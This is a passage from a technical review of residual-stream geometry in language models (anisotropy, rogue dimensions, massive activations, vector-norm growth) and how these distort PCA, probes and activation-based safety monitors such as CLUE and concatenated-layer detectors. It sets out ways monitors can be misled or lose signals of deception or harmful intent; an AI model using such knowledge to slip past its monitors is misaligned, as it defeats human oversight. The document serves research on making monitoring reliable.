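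After standardization, similarity scores from the late layers matched human judgments about as well as those from the middle layers, or better. The measurement therefore caused at least part of the apparent loss of word meaning in late layers, which earlier researchers had attributed to those layers specializing in prediction. Researchers still use this correction. In *Everyone Was Right*, Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026) divided each coordinate by its standard deviation before analyzing how Pythia and OPT-type models represent words, because rogue dimensions would otherwise have dominated the result.

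### Why single coordinates stand out

Strong features in a transformer's residual stream do not spread evenly over its d coordinates, although nothing in the design gives individual coordinates an obvious special role. If we rotate the residual stream and apply the matching rotation to every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, the model computes essentially the same function. We would therefore expect each coordinate to hold something like 1/√d of a strong feature's length. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) investigates why the spread is uneven.

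The study examined a model built at Anthropic with 200 million parameters and activation vectors of 1,280 coordinates. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 coordinates took values beyond ±6 at some point in a test batch. The study also used a more general test, kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean divided by the squared variance. Kurtosis equals 3 for a bell curve, the distribution a vector's coordinates should follow if features lie in random directions. The measured values were far above 3, but randomly rotating the same vectors brought their kurtosis almost exactly to 3.

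Two possible causes of the outliers were LayerNorm, which treats coordinates individually, and limited numerical precision. Elhage and colleagues trained a model whose normalization had no mean subtraction and a single gain for all coordinates, and the outliers remained. To test precision, they rotated the trained model, which hardly changed its prediction loss. They also trained models with a fixed random rotation between the residual stream and the layers. These models learned as well as the original, but the outliers moved from the residual stream to the coordinates in which the layers compute. When each layer had its own rotation, the outliers nearly vanished from those coordinates too.

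The remaining candidate was Adam, the optimizer that adjusts the weights during training. Adam divides each weight's update by a running estimate of its typical gradient size, so it treats the coordinate axes differently from other directions. Elhage and colleagues blamed Adam tentatively, by elimination, and did not train a model with a different optimizer.

A rotation leaves every cosine, every Euclidean distance and the variance along PC1 unchanged, so explaining why outliers lie along axes does not by itself explain why a few directions dominate. The alignment does matter for remedies such as standardization, which rescales each coordinate separately. Standardization works well when the dominant direction lies close to an axis. If the same variance were spread evenly over all the coordinates, dividing by their standard deviations would leave the direction as dominant as before.

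### Whether anisotropy is inherent

Cai, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Isotropy in the Contextual Embedding Space*, argued that the narrow cone is partly an effect of looking at all the vectors at once. They found isolated clusters and low-dimensional surfaces in the space, and once they accounted for these, the vectors were isotropic. For example, two round clouds of points far apart vary mostly along the line between them when taken together, but each cloud varies equally in all directions around its own center. *On Isotropy Calibration of Transformers* (2021) describes the result as local isotropy and suggests that such models may already make full use of their space. The cluster explanation is compatible with Timkey and van Schijndel's account, since one coordinate with two typical values would be enough to split the vectors into two clusters.

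The cause of anisotropy is also disputed. The usual explanation was that training repeatedly pushes the vectors of rare words in the same direction, and the whole space drifts with them. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) reasoned in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* that, if this were right, models that read characters or bytes should be much less anisotropic. Every such model they tested was clearly anisotropic in at least one layer, and those that work purely with characters or bytes seemed even more so. In the speech models they tested, every layer had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.2. The vision transformers varied, with one isotropic and another nearly so, and most of the convolution-based vision models were isotropic.

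Godey and colleagues proposed that attention favors anisotropy. An attention head compares a "query" vector from one position with "key" vectors from other positions and attends most where the dot product is largest. In an untrained transformer block, adding a longer shared vector to all the inputs made attention more concentrated on a few positions. In BERT-type models, average queries and keys moved along a common line during training, in the same or opposite directions, as attention became more concentrated.

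The proposed mechanism needs more than alignment between the average query and the average key to sharpen attention. A query can be written as q̄ + a and a key as k̄ + b, where q̄ and k̄ are the averages. For a given query, the part of the dot product that involves k̄ is the same for every key, so the softmax cancels it. Sharper attention has to come from (q̄ + a)·b, in which a longer average query magnifies the differences between keys. Godey and colleagues acknowledged that they showed correlations and did not prove that attention needs anisotropy to become sharp.

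In *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers*, Machina and Mercer (2024) found that the large Pythia models have isotropic embedding spaces and that training optimizes their final LayerNorm for isotropy. They also reported that anisotropic models do not develop during training as earlier theories predicted. The Pythia results refute the claim that transformers always become anisotropic, but not the weaker claim that they usually do. Isotropy that depends on the final LayerNorm also does not guarantee isotropy in the middle layers, which monitors often read.

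More recent work points toward training as a large part of the explanation. Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, followed Pythia, SmolLM2 and EuroBERT models through training and estimated the directions in which representations already varied. The gradients, which determine how training changes the model, were unusually strong along these directions compared with directions at right angles to them. Training would then keep reinforcing a small set of directions. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) found that larger training batches consistently raised effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions a matrix uses, and that weaker weight decay substantially lowered it. Neither had consistent effects on performance. If ordinary training settings can change the geometry this much, the architecture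 alone does not determine it.

### Whether the dominant dimensions carry information

Anisotropy could be useful to a model whatever its cause. Mickus, Grönroos and Attieh (2024), in *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers*, pointed out that isotropy is incompatible with clusters and so works against linear classification. Suppose two equally common classes have averages at +5 and −5 along one direction, and the variance within each class is 1 in every direction. The total variance is then 26 along that direction and 1 along every other. A dominant direction can therefore be the signal a monitor needs, and a method that automatically discards the top components would remove it.

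In *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023) challenged the view that rogue dimensions contribute little. They fine-tuned eight models on five two-way classification tasks, then tried to do each task by applying a threshold to the highest-variance dimension alone. In GPT-2, average performance fell only from 81.90 to 79.66. The method worked much less well in BERT, where performance fell from 83.58 to 69.43, and in RoBERTa, where it fell from 88.17 to 71.21. On one task in BERT, however, the dimension with the fifth-highest variance did nearly as well as the full model.

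These results contradict the earlier ablations less directly than they seem to. Fine-tuning adjusts the whole model to the task, so it may encode the answer in a coordinate that was already large. Timkey and van Schijndel examined models without such tuning. Activation monitors also usually read models that nobody trained to produce the monitor's label. Moreover, Rudman and colleagues showed only that one coordinate can suffice for the task, and other coordinates may hold the same information.

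Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) provide stronger evidence against Timkey and van Schijndel's conclusion in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*. They tested eight larger models without fine-tuning, looking for last-layer coordinates with extreme values on at least half of 50,000 Wikipedia passages, and found between 4 and 38 per model. Massive activations, by contrast, appear at only a few tokens. Zeroing 38 outlier coordinates in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model cut its accuracy at predicting the next token from 49.9% to 32.2%, and zeroing 24 in OLMo 2 cut it from 52.1% to 41.0%. Zeroing equally many random coordinates changed accuracy by no more than 0.1%. In OPT and Gemma, however, zeroing the outliers lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

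In most of these models, the outliers raise the scores of common words, and the other coordinates outweigh them when a rarer word fits. When Macocco and colleagues kept only OLMo 2's 24 outliers, the model predicted "the" for 21,532 of the 50,000 passages. The outliers help the model predict words, but a monitor that reads the last layer could easily respond to how common the expected next word is instead of to the model's behavior. Most of these coordinates were not outliers in earlier layers, so the finding may not apply to monitors placed there. Machina and Mercer classed the large Pythia models as isotropic, but the largest had 36 outliers, so an isotropic space can apparently still contain them.

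Norm growth can confound the reported benefits of anisotropy. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) reports that layers with higher anisotropy tended to keep the representations of different texts further apart, and suggests that anisotropy may help prevent collisions. But it measured separation by the smallest raw Euclidean distance, which increased with depth. Dividing distances by each layer's typical norm would make the comparison fairer.

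### Tests on newer models

In *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026) examined 21 models, including Qwen3 and SmolLM3 from 2025. They asked how much the models share representations between languages, and whether this predicts how well a model fine-tuned in English does the same tasks in other languages. For each layer, they recorded the average cosine similarity between random pairs of representations and the number of principal components needed to explain 98% of the variance.

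| Model | Average cosine | Components for 98% of variance | Transfer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 0.99 | 3,477 | 0.41 |
| XGLM-4.5B | 0.90 | 1,702 | 0.55 |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 0.95 | 2 | 0.60 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.99 | 2 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.99 | 2 | 0.67 |

OPT and Qwen3 have the same average cosine, but OPT spreads its variance over thousands of directions, while Qwen3 concentrates it in two. Current models therefore still differ in whether they have a large shared mean or a large variance, and the average cosine alone is not enough to tell which one a model has.

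Holmström and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B can encode language identity outside the directions with the most variance. One method they tested keeps the components holding 98% of the variance, then counts how often a token fits another language's cluster better than its own. It gave the model a sharing score of 0.90, which would suggest that the model hardly distinguishes languages. They checked this with linear probes that had to pick one of ten languages. At the layers with high sharing scores, probes on the retained components did no better than chance, while probes on the discarded components were 96% to 99% accurate.

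The models that transferred best were also among the most anisotropic, so anisotropy evidently did not prevent good performance. It also did not ruin every measurement. A score that counts how often a token's nearest neighbors by cosine come from other languages had a rank correlation of 0.90 with transfer, and subtracting the mean vector changed it by only 0.003 on average. Signals of deception or harmful intent might lie in higher-variance directions than language identity does, but a monitor that keeps only the top principal components could lose a signal that an ordinary linear probe detects almost perfectly.

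## Gemma 3: a first principal component that measures vector length

PCA removes an offset shared by all vectors if the offset is the same for every input. If the offset keeps its direction but varies in length between inputs, subtracting the mean leaves that variation in place, and PC1 can end up measuring vector length. Lee (2026), in *When Language Describes the Impossible*, documented a nearly perfect case in Gemma 3 4B, an open Google model with 34 layers and 2,560 numbers per vector.

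Lee tested whether the model represents contradictions and paradoxes differently from coherent statements, using 85 prompts in 17 families. Each family had one puzzling statement, three variations on it and one coherent control. In one family, the puzzling statement was "This sentence is false" and the control was "The previous sentence is false". The model had to label each statement as coherent, contradiction, paradox or underdetermined, and Lee recorded the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer began. The model gave the expected label for 47 of the 85 prompts. It answered "paradox" 58 times, although that was the expected label for only 32 prompts.

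Lee ran PCA separately at layers 0, 12, 18 and 33. At layer 12, the first two components together held 94.3% of the variance, compared with 52.4% to 74.4% at the other three layers. PC1 alone held 92.2%. Its scores had a correlation of 0.99995 with the activation norm, so its large share reflects differences in vector length and isn't evidence that the prompts differed mainly in one property that the model represents strongly. When Lee scaled every vector to length 1 and repeated the PCA, PC1's share fell to 26.1%.

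### Why PC1 returns the norm

Suppose each activation has the form

x = r·u + e

where u is a unit vector that is the same for every input, r is a length that varies, and e is everything else. To keep the algebra short, let e be at right angles to u and uncorrelated with r. The covariance matrix of the activations is then

Cov(x) = Var(r)·u uᵀ + Cov(e)

Along u the variance is Var(r), and at right angles to u it comes only from e. If Var(r) is larger than the variance of e in any single direction, PC1 is u. The score of an input on PC1 is u·(x − x̄) = r − r̄, and its norm is

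‖x‖ = √(r² + ‖e‖²) ≈ r + ‖e‖²/(2r)

The last term is small when e is short compared with r, so the score and the norm are almost equal apart from a constant, and their correlation is close to 1.

In this idealized model, if PC1 explains 92.2% of the variance, the total variance of e over all its directions is only about 8.5% of Var(r). This means e typically deviates from its average by about 0.29 standard deviations of r. All the differences between paradoxes, contradictions and coherent statements that do not affect vector length have to fit into that remaining variance.

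The result depends on both norm variation and anisotropy. If the lengths varied but the directions were evenly spread, the variance would be equal in every direction, so no component would dominate. If the vectors all pointed roughly the same way but had the same length, subtracting the mean would remove nearly all of what they share.

PC1 can hold nearly all the variance in a dataset and still be unrelated to a label. In a toy example, the vectors (100, 1), (100, −1), (140, 1) and (140, −1) are labeled by the sign of their second coordinate. The first coordinate has a variance of 400 and the second a variance of 1, so PC1 is the first coordinate and holds 99.75% of the variance, but it doesn't help predict the label. Dividing each vector by its length brings the first coordinate close to 1 in all four, and PC1 becomes the second coordinate. Real data are rarely this simple, and Lee used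 the normalized PCA only to diagnose the effect of scale, not to interpret the new PC1.

A monitor that used the raw PC1 at layer 12 would therefore rank prompts by the length of their last vector, whether or not that length was related to harm.

### A supervised probe on the same vectors

Lee also standardized every coordinate and trained a logistic regression at each depth to tell coherent statements from the rest. Lee kept each family together in cross-validation, so the probe was never tested on a rewording of a statement it had trained on. Lee measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, for which chance is 0.5.

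The probe's balanced accuracy was 0.50 at the embedding and 0.69 at layer 12, and peaked at 0.79 at layer 18. A classifier given only the number of tokens reached 0.54, and classifiers based on words and on short character sequences reached 0.49 and 0.52. The layer 18 probe also did better than the model's own answers, which had a balanced accuracy of 0.67 when Lee grouped them into coherent and not coherent.

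At layer 12, over 90% of the variance reflected vector length, and a PCA plot showed no clean clusters. A probe could still recover some information about coherence, so the plot alone would have been misleading about what the vectors contain.

It is less certain how far this probe detected coherence itself. Every coherent example was a control, and every other example was a puzzling statement or a variation on one, so the label is confounded with the prompt's role in the study. The probe could have learned some other difference between the two roles. For instance, several of the puzzling statements contain unusual qualifications, such as "in the same geometric respect", which their controls lack. The word-based classifiers performed poorly, which makes a simple vocabulary cue less likely but does not rule out subtler cues. Shuffling the labels within families gave a corrected P value of 0.018,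 which is fair evidence that the result was not due to chance but does not address the confound.

The sample also has only 17 coherent prompts, so misclassifying one lowers balanced accuracy by about three percentage points. None of the baselines used the activation norm, so the norm might have contributed to the probe's accuracy as well. Lee describes the study as exploratory. The PCA result is more reliable than the probe result because it doesn't depend on the labels.

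A much larger measurement also suggests that a component can hold most of the variance without holding most of the information. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) examined 65,535 activations from the middle of Pythia-1.4B, where PC1 holds about 96% of the variance. The correlation between PC1 and the norm was above 0.999, both for first tokens and for all other tokens. PC1 explained only 5% of the variation in how uncertain the model was about the next token, while a linear model using the activations with PC1 removed explained 74%.

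### How massive activations arise

In many models, the extreme differences in length come from massive activations. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen et al., 2024) introduced the term for values that exceed 100 and are at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude in the same layer's output. In Llama 2 7B, the largest value was 2,622 and the median was 0.2. A layer's output for a short text contained roughly 40,000 values, of which at most four were massive activations. They were always in the same two coordinates and appeared at the first token and at the first full stop or line break.

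Setting those four values to zero cut the model's average accuracy on five benchmarks from 68.95% to 36.75%. Setting them to their averages over other texts left accuracy at 68.94%. The model evidently relies on these values, but they are nearly constant and carry very little information about the text.

In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) traced how Llama and Qwen models produce them. One or two early blocks, mostly feed-forward ones, write the spike. In Llama 2 7B, this happens in the second layer. A feed-forward block in these models multiplies two linear functions of its normalized input h̃, so its output can grow with the square of the input. For the few coordinates k that spike, the output is approximately

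output(k) ≈ λ(k)·(s·h̃)²

where λ(k) is very large and s is a unit vector that is nearly the same for all of them. Normalization gives h̃ a squared length of 4,096 in this model, so (s·h̃)² averages 1 if h̃ points in a random direction but reaches 4,096 if h̃ points exactly along s. Only tokens that line up with s therefore spike, and when they do, all the affected coordinates spike together in nearly fixed proportions. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, report an even simpler trigger. They found that a single coordinate of the block's input, fixed for each model, controls whether the spike appears.

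The first token lines up with s because it can attend only to itself. Attention therefore applies the same linear map to it whatever the rest of the prompt contains, and training can shape that map to turn the token's vector toward s. In seven Llama and Qwen models, Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that more than 98% of vocabulary items produced a spike when placed first. Full stops and line breaks attend largely to themselves in the early layers, so they can line up with s in the same way.

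Intermediate blocks write values to these coordinates that are typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the spike, so the spike passes through the middle of the network almost unchanged. Near the end, one or a few blocks cancel it by writing values of similar size and opposite sign. The spike dominates in the middle layers, where researchers often place monitors.

Spikes help create attention sinks, which are tokens that draw a large share of attention regardless of their meaning. When normalization rescales a spiking vector, everything except the spike becomes tiny, so all spiking tokens look nearly the same to the attention heads. A head can then learn to attend to them by default. According to *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025), a head that attends to a sink leaves the stream nearly unchanged, because the sink contributes a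 vector of almost zero length.

### From one long vector to a dominant direction

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also proved that a single long vector is enough to create a dominant direction. Let M be the squared norm of the first token in a text, R the sum of the squared norms of the other tokens, and α a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well the others line up with the first. Then the largest singular value σ₁ of the matrix of activations satisfies

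σ₁² ≥ M + αR

The squared singular values sum to M + R. If the first vector in a 128-token text is 100 times as long as each of the others, then M is 10,000 and R is 127, in units of an ordinary vector's squared length. One direction therefore accounts for at least 10,000/10,127, or 98.7%, of the total, even if α is 0.

The theorem applies to one text at a time without subtracting the mean, unlike PCA on activations pooled from many texts. The difference is small when spikes are rare. If one vector in 128 equals 100u and the others have length 1 and are evenly spread, the variance along u is about (1/128)(127/128)·100², or 77.5, while all the other directions together contribute about 1. PC1 again holds about 98.7% of the variance. Subtracting the mean barely reduces the spike's share, because the mean has length less than 1 and the spike has length 100.

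An experiment on Llama 3 8B supports the causal part of the argument. When Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues deleted the first layer's feed-forward output at the start token, that token's norm stayed within a factor of two of the other tokens' norms, the attention sinks vanished, and the activations no longer collapsed toward one direction. In the unmodified models, linear probes on question answering and sentiment did best between about a quarter and three quarters of the way through the network, where that collapse is strongest. This fits Lee's finding that a dominant PC1 does not prevent a probe from working.

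Researchers still disagree about whether models need massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with an extra normalization on each block's output. The largest activation fell from 3,818 to 520, while sinks remained about as common and prediction improved slightly. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) reports that massive activations reappeared in small models with a separate, protected channel for the representation used to produce the answer, and presents this as evidence that they serve a function. Both results could hold if massive activations are useful and arise readily in training, but models can also learn substitutes for them.

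Gemma 3 normalizes block outputs but still has massive activations. The normalization has a learned gain, so it does not guarantee small values. In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) had to run the Gemma 3 models at higher numerical precision because some activations exceeded 65,536, roughly the largest value that the usual 16-bit format can store. In Gemma 3 4B, the largest activations tended to grow with depth, and they also occurred at ordinary words.

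Massive activations matter for Lee's result because they also occur at ordinary words. Lee's data contained only the last token of each prompt, so a spike at the first token cannot have produced the dominant PC1 directly. A massive activation at the last token would explain it if its size varied between prompts. This is a plausible guess, but Lee did not test it by breaking the norm down by coordinate.

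Vector length also distorted a different measurement in a larger Gemma 3 model. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* measures how similar the layers are within each of sixteen models. Only Gemma 3 12B had layers that were less similar than a simple reference predicted. Scaling each token's vector to length 1 before averaging made it fit the pattern of the other fifteen.

### PC1 by layer and by token

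Delisle and Tan were mainly concerned with the effect on sparse autoencoders. They measured PC1's share of the variance at each of Pythia-160M's 12 layers, which are numbered from 0.

| Point in Pythia-160M | PC1's share of variance |
|---|---|
| Embedding | 5.0% |
| Layer 0 | 9.8% |
| Layer 1 | 21.0% |
| Layer 2 | 59.4% |
| Layer 3 | 92.7% |
| Layer 6 | 92.4% |
| Layer 9 | 78.1% |
| Layer 10 | 45.4% |
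| Layer 11 | 64.0% |
| After final normalization | 6.0% |

In three untrained copies of the model, PC1 never explained much more than 5% of the variance at any layer, so its dominance comes from training. The steep rise up to layer 3 fits the account of early feed-forward blocks. When Delisle and Tan removed the PC1 component from the output of layer 3's feed-forward network, prediction loss rose from 3.98 to 4.75, while removing a random direction changed almost nothing. The fall from 64% to 6% at the end is expected if PC1 mostly reflects vector length, although the final normalization also rescales individual coordinates, which may explain part of the fall.

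Researchers sometimes choose a layer because a few components explain most of its variance. In this model, this would lead them to choose layers 3 to 8, where the share is high mostly because a few vectors are very long.

If only the first token has long vectors, leaving it out should solve the problem. Delisle and Tan tested this by refitting PCA without that token, on texts of up to 128 tokens.

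| Model | PC1's share, all tokens | PC1's share, first token excluded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% |
| Pythia-160M | 92.4% | 88.2% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% |

The exclusion removed the dominant direction in GPT-2 and Llama but had almost no effect in Qwen and little in the Pythia models. Delisle and Tan found a similar difference when they replaced each activation's PC1 value with the average for its position in the text and let the model continue from there. Llama's prediction loss stayed at 2.60, so its PC1 contained nothing important beyond the position. Qwen's rose from 2.58 to 4.44, so its PC1 must also distinguish between tokens at the same position. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) likewise finds that some models have sinks unlike the one at the start of the text.

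Excluding the first token can also fail within a single model if the input format changes. Llama's software normally adds a special marker at the start of every text. Without the marker, PC1 held 98.2% of the variance, and excluding the first token only reduced this to 91.3%. In Gemma-2-2B, omitting the marker reduced PC1's share from 76.5% to 8.8%, even without excluding any tokens. Owen and colleagues likewise found that massive activations appeared in Gemma-2-2B only when the marker was present.

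Excluding vectors by length works without knowing where the spikes are. In Qwen3-8B, Delisle and Tan dropped activations more than five times as long as the median. At layer 7 this removed only 0.8% of them but cut PC1's share from 99.7% to 2.9%. The cutoff must be chosen carefully, because at layer 30 a threshold of 20 times the median removed almost nothing and left PC1 at 75%. A deployed monitor that reads only one token per prompt also can't skip that token's vector when it is long. Excluding the first token changes nothing for such a monitor or for Lee's data, and the norm has to be handled in the vectors that remain.

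## CLUE: class distances that rise with depth

Excluding or rescaling long vectors deals with differences in length within one layer, but a method that combines several layers must also deal with differences between them, because activation norms usually grow with depth. *CLUE* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents such a method, which judges whether a model's attempt at a problem succeeded by comparing the changes in its activations at every layer with those from past successes and failures. CLUE verifies correctness, not safety, but it shares its design with safety detectors that read all layers. Liang and colleagues argue that the signal gets stronger with depth, but the evidence they emphasize is the distance between the two classes, which would grow with the norm even if the signal did not get stronger.

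### How CLUE scores an attempt

Reasoning models write their working between two markers before they answer. CLUE records the activations of all L layers at the opening marker and again at the closing one. This gives two matrices with L rows and D columns, where D is the length of one activation vector. CLUE keeps only their difference,

ΔH = H(end) − H(start)

The subtraction is meant to remove the prompt's influence and leave the change that the reasoning produced. It also discards everything between the two markers. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) groups CLUE with other methods that reduce a model's reasoning to a single summary.

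For each model, Liang and colleagues sampled 32 solutions to every problem in a set of older competition mathematics. They drew 10,000 correct and 10,000 incorrect solutions and averaged the difference matrices in each group, which gave a success matrix and a failure matrix. The distance between two matrices A and B is

d(A, B) = (1/L) Σ ‖a(l) − b(l)‖

where a(l) and b(l) are the rows for layer l. CLUE labels a new attempt correct if its ΔH is closer to the success matrix than to the failure matrix. Nothing else is learned from the data.

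The main test used 64 solutions to each problem in the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition. The table adds the accuracy of always guessing the more common outcome, calculated from each model's average success rate.

| Solutions judged | CLUE | GPT-4o, shown the answer only | Always guessing the more common outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-1.5B, AIME 2024 | 80.9% | 58.6% | 55.0% |
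| Nemotron-1.5B, AIME 2025 | 85.2% | 59.2% | 65.0% |
| Polaris-4B, AIME 2024 | 81.1% | 80.1% | 79.2% |
| Polaris-4B, AIME 2025 | 77.7% | 73.0% | 75.4% |

CLUE clearly works on Nemotron's solutions. On Polaris's, its accuracy is only about two points above the guessing rule, because most of the solutions are correct. Balanced accuracy is a fairer measure here, at about 70% and 75% for Polaris and 80% and 85% for Nemotron. Beating GPT-4o is little evidence of CLUE's quality, because GPT-4o is a weak judge by current standards.

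CLUE can also rank solutions by their distance from the success matrix. A majority vote among Nemotron's 16 best-ranked solutions solved 70.0% of AIME 2024, compared with 56.7% for a vote among all 64, a gain of four of the 30 problems. Results were weaker outside mathematics. On a mixed set of questions from physics, law, finance and other fields, CLUE correctly classified 60.4% of Nemotron's solutions. These solutions were split into groups of 1,263 and 2,737, presumably the correct and incorrect ones. If so, always guessing the larger class would have scored 68.4%.

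None of the baselines used the length of the reasoning or the norm of ΔH alone. If failed attempts tend to run longer, some of CLUE's accuracy could come from length.

### What a growing distance shows

To find where the signal lies, Liang and colleagues measured the distance between the success and failure averages separately at each layer:

D(l) = ‖V(succ, l) − V(fail, l)‖

D(l) rose with depth and usually peaked in the last layers. They concluded that deeper layers encode correctness more explicitly and separably.

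That conclusion doesn't follow from the curve. Suppose each layer simply multiplied every vector by the same factor g. The differences in ΔH would then also grow by g, as would both class averages, so

D(l+1) = ‖g·V(succ, l) − g·V(fail, l)‖ = g·D(l)

But the spread within each class would also grow by g. Every attempt would keep its place relative to the two averages, so classifiers applied to consecutive layers would make exactly the same mistakes. At GPT-2 XL's growth rate, D would rise 4.9-fold over 36 layers with no gain in separability. *Transformer Block Coupling and its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs* (2024) reports such exponential growth for most token trajectories in the models it examined.

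Separability depends on D relative to the spread. If the two classes are equally common and follow bell curves with the same standard deviation s along the line joining their averages, assigning each attempt to the nearer average is correct with probability

Φ(D / 2s)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With D = 2 and s = 2, the accuracy is 69%. Multiplying both by 4.9 leaves it at 69%. If D only triples while s grows 4.9-fold, accuracy falls to 62%, even though the plotted distance has risen steeply.

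Liang and colleagues don't report accuracy for each layer, which would have settled whether only the scale changes with depth. They do show PCA plots for a shallow, a middle and the final layer. Correct and incorrect solutions mostly overlap in the shallow layer, begin to separate in the middle one and form compact clusters in the last. Each plot comes from a separate PCA, so a uniform change of scale would alter only the numbers on the axes. The plots are therefore better evidence than the distance curve, and they suggest that more than the scale changes.

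The plots support the claim that correctness accounts for a larger share of the variance in deeper layers, but not that deeper layers contain more information about correctness. A two-dimensional plot shows only the directions with the most variance, and the classes could be well separated in other directions, as languages are in Qwen3-8B.

Other work offers some support that does not depend on scale. *Right Makes Might* (2026) compared Qwen3-4B's last-layer activations across solutions, just before the model began to write the final answer. Pairs of correct solutions had higher cosine similarity than pairs with at least one wrong solution. However, correct solutions to the same problem lead to the same answer, so their vectors may be similar because the model is about to write the same thing. The comparison also covers only one layer. *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026) measured how far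 activations move between reasoning steps, in both Euclidean and cosine distance. By either measure, correct and incorrect solutions did not differ significantly in the early steps but diverged in later ones. This is evidence that correctness affects the geometry at later reasoning steps, which are distinct from later layers.

Scale also affects CLUE's own verdicts. CLUE averages distances over layers, so a layer with larger vectors counts for more. If vectors grew by 4.5% per layer across 36 layers, with the same relative differences throughout, the last quarter of the layers would supply about 41% of the total distance. This creates no false signal, because every attempt contributes the same layers, but it makes CLUE rely more on late layers without evidence that they are more informative. Dividing each layer's distance by its typical value would remove the imbalance. Layerwise Convergence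 Fingerprinting, a safety detector that also reads all layers, rescales each layer in a similar way.

### Pooling two layers: an illustration

The problem is worse when an analysis pools vectors from several layers and looks for structure without labels. The numbers below are invented, but the ratio of the norms matches the growth in GPT-2 XL's norms over 36 layers.

Take equal numbers of vectors from an early and a late layer. The two layer means point in the same direction and have norms of 100 and 488. Within each layer, half the vectors belong to class A and half to class B, and the class averages differ by 5% of the norm, at right angles to the layer mean. The gap between classes is thus 5 in the early layer and 24.4 in the late one. Leaving out all other variation, the two sources of variance are

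between layers: ((488 − 100)/2)² ≈ 37,600

between classes: (2.5² + 12.2²)/2 ≈ 78

PC1 points along the shared mean direction, holds 99.8% of the variance and shows only which layer a vector came from. k-means with two groups also separates the vectors by layer, because it searches for the split with the smallest average squared distance to the group centers. That average is about 78 when the vectors are split by layer and about 37,660 when they are split by class.

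With three groups, k-means would put the whole early layer in one group and split the late layer into classes A and B, because splitting the late layer reduces the variance within groups far more than splitting the early one. A researcher might conclude that the model distinguishes A from B only at depth, but the classes are equally distinct in both layers relative to the norm. That conclusion would repeat the error of reading D(l) as a measure of signal strength. A plot of the first two components would give the same false impression, with the classes fanning out from left to right.

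Dividing each layer by its mean norm solves the problem if the layer means are parallel, because the division makes them coincide. If they differ by an angle θ, a variance of sin²(θ/2) remains between them, while the variance between classes is 0.025² = 0.000625. The variance between layers is again the larger of the two once θ exceeds about 3 degrees. Real layer means could easily differ by more than that, since in Pythia-410m a typical token's vector turns by about 26 degrees at each middle layer, although the means may turn less.

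Subtracting each layer's own mean removes the difference in position regardless of the angle, but it leaves the difference in scale, so the late layer still dominates the remaining structure.

| Treatment of each layer | Variance between layers, means parallel | Variance between layers, means 10° apart | Late layer's share of variance between classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | 99.8% | 96% |
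| Divide by its mean norm | 0% | 92% | 50% |
| Subtract its mean | 0% | 0% | 96% |
| Subtract its mean, then divide by its mean norm | 0% | 0% | 50% |

Even the last treatment assumes that the difference between A and B points the same way in both layers. If its direction changes with depth, a pooled analysis may miss the difference or show it as two unrelated directions.

### Probes on concatenated layers

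Some detectors concatenate the vectors from all layers into one long vector per input. Every input then includes every layer, so layer identity can't separate the inputs. But the layers still differ in scale, which affects a trained probe.

Probe training usually adds a ridge penalty, λ‖w‖², which discourages large weights. Suppose the same feature has size 1 in an early layer and size 4.9 in a late one. Adding an amount c to the score takes a weight of c on the early copy but only c/4.9 on the late copy, so the penalties are λc² and about λc²/24. If both copies are equally informative, the solution with the smallest total penalty uses both, but 96% of the contribution comes from the late layer. The probe may rely more on the late copy even when the early one is somewhat cleaner.

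The weights can compensate for scale if there is no penalty, or enough data to make it unimportant. Those conditions are hard to meet with concatenated layers, because a model with 32 layers and 4,096 coordinates per layer gives the probe 131,072 weights, often more than there are training examples. The usual remedy is to standardize each layer first. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) does so even though it trains a separate probe for each layer. It warns that raw activations, which it says most earlier work used, can make comparisons between layers less reliable.

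Angles between concatenated vectors have a similar weakness. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, describe an input by its angles to several hundred reference examples, called anchors, so that a probe trained on one model can work on another. They compute each angle from the raw activations of all layers joined together. If h(l) and a(l) are the vectors of the input and the anchor at layer l, and h and a are the joined vectors, the cosine is

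cos(h, a) = Σ ‖h(l)‖·‖a(l)‖·cos(h(l), a(l)) / (‖h‖·‖a‖)

This removes the total length but weights each layer by the product of its norms. With a norm of 100 in the early layer and 488 in the late one, the late layer again has 24 times the weight.

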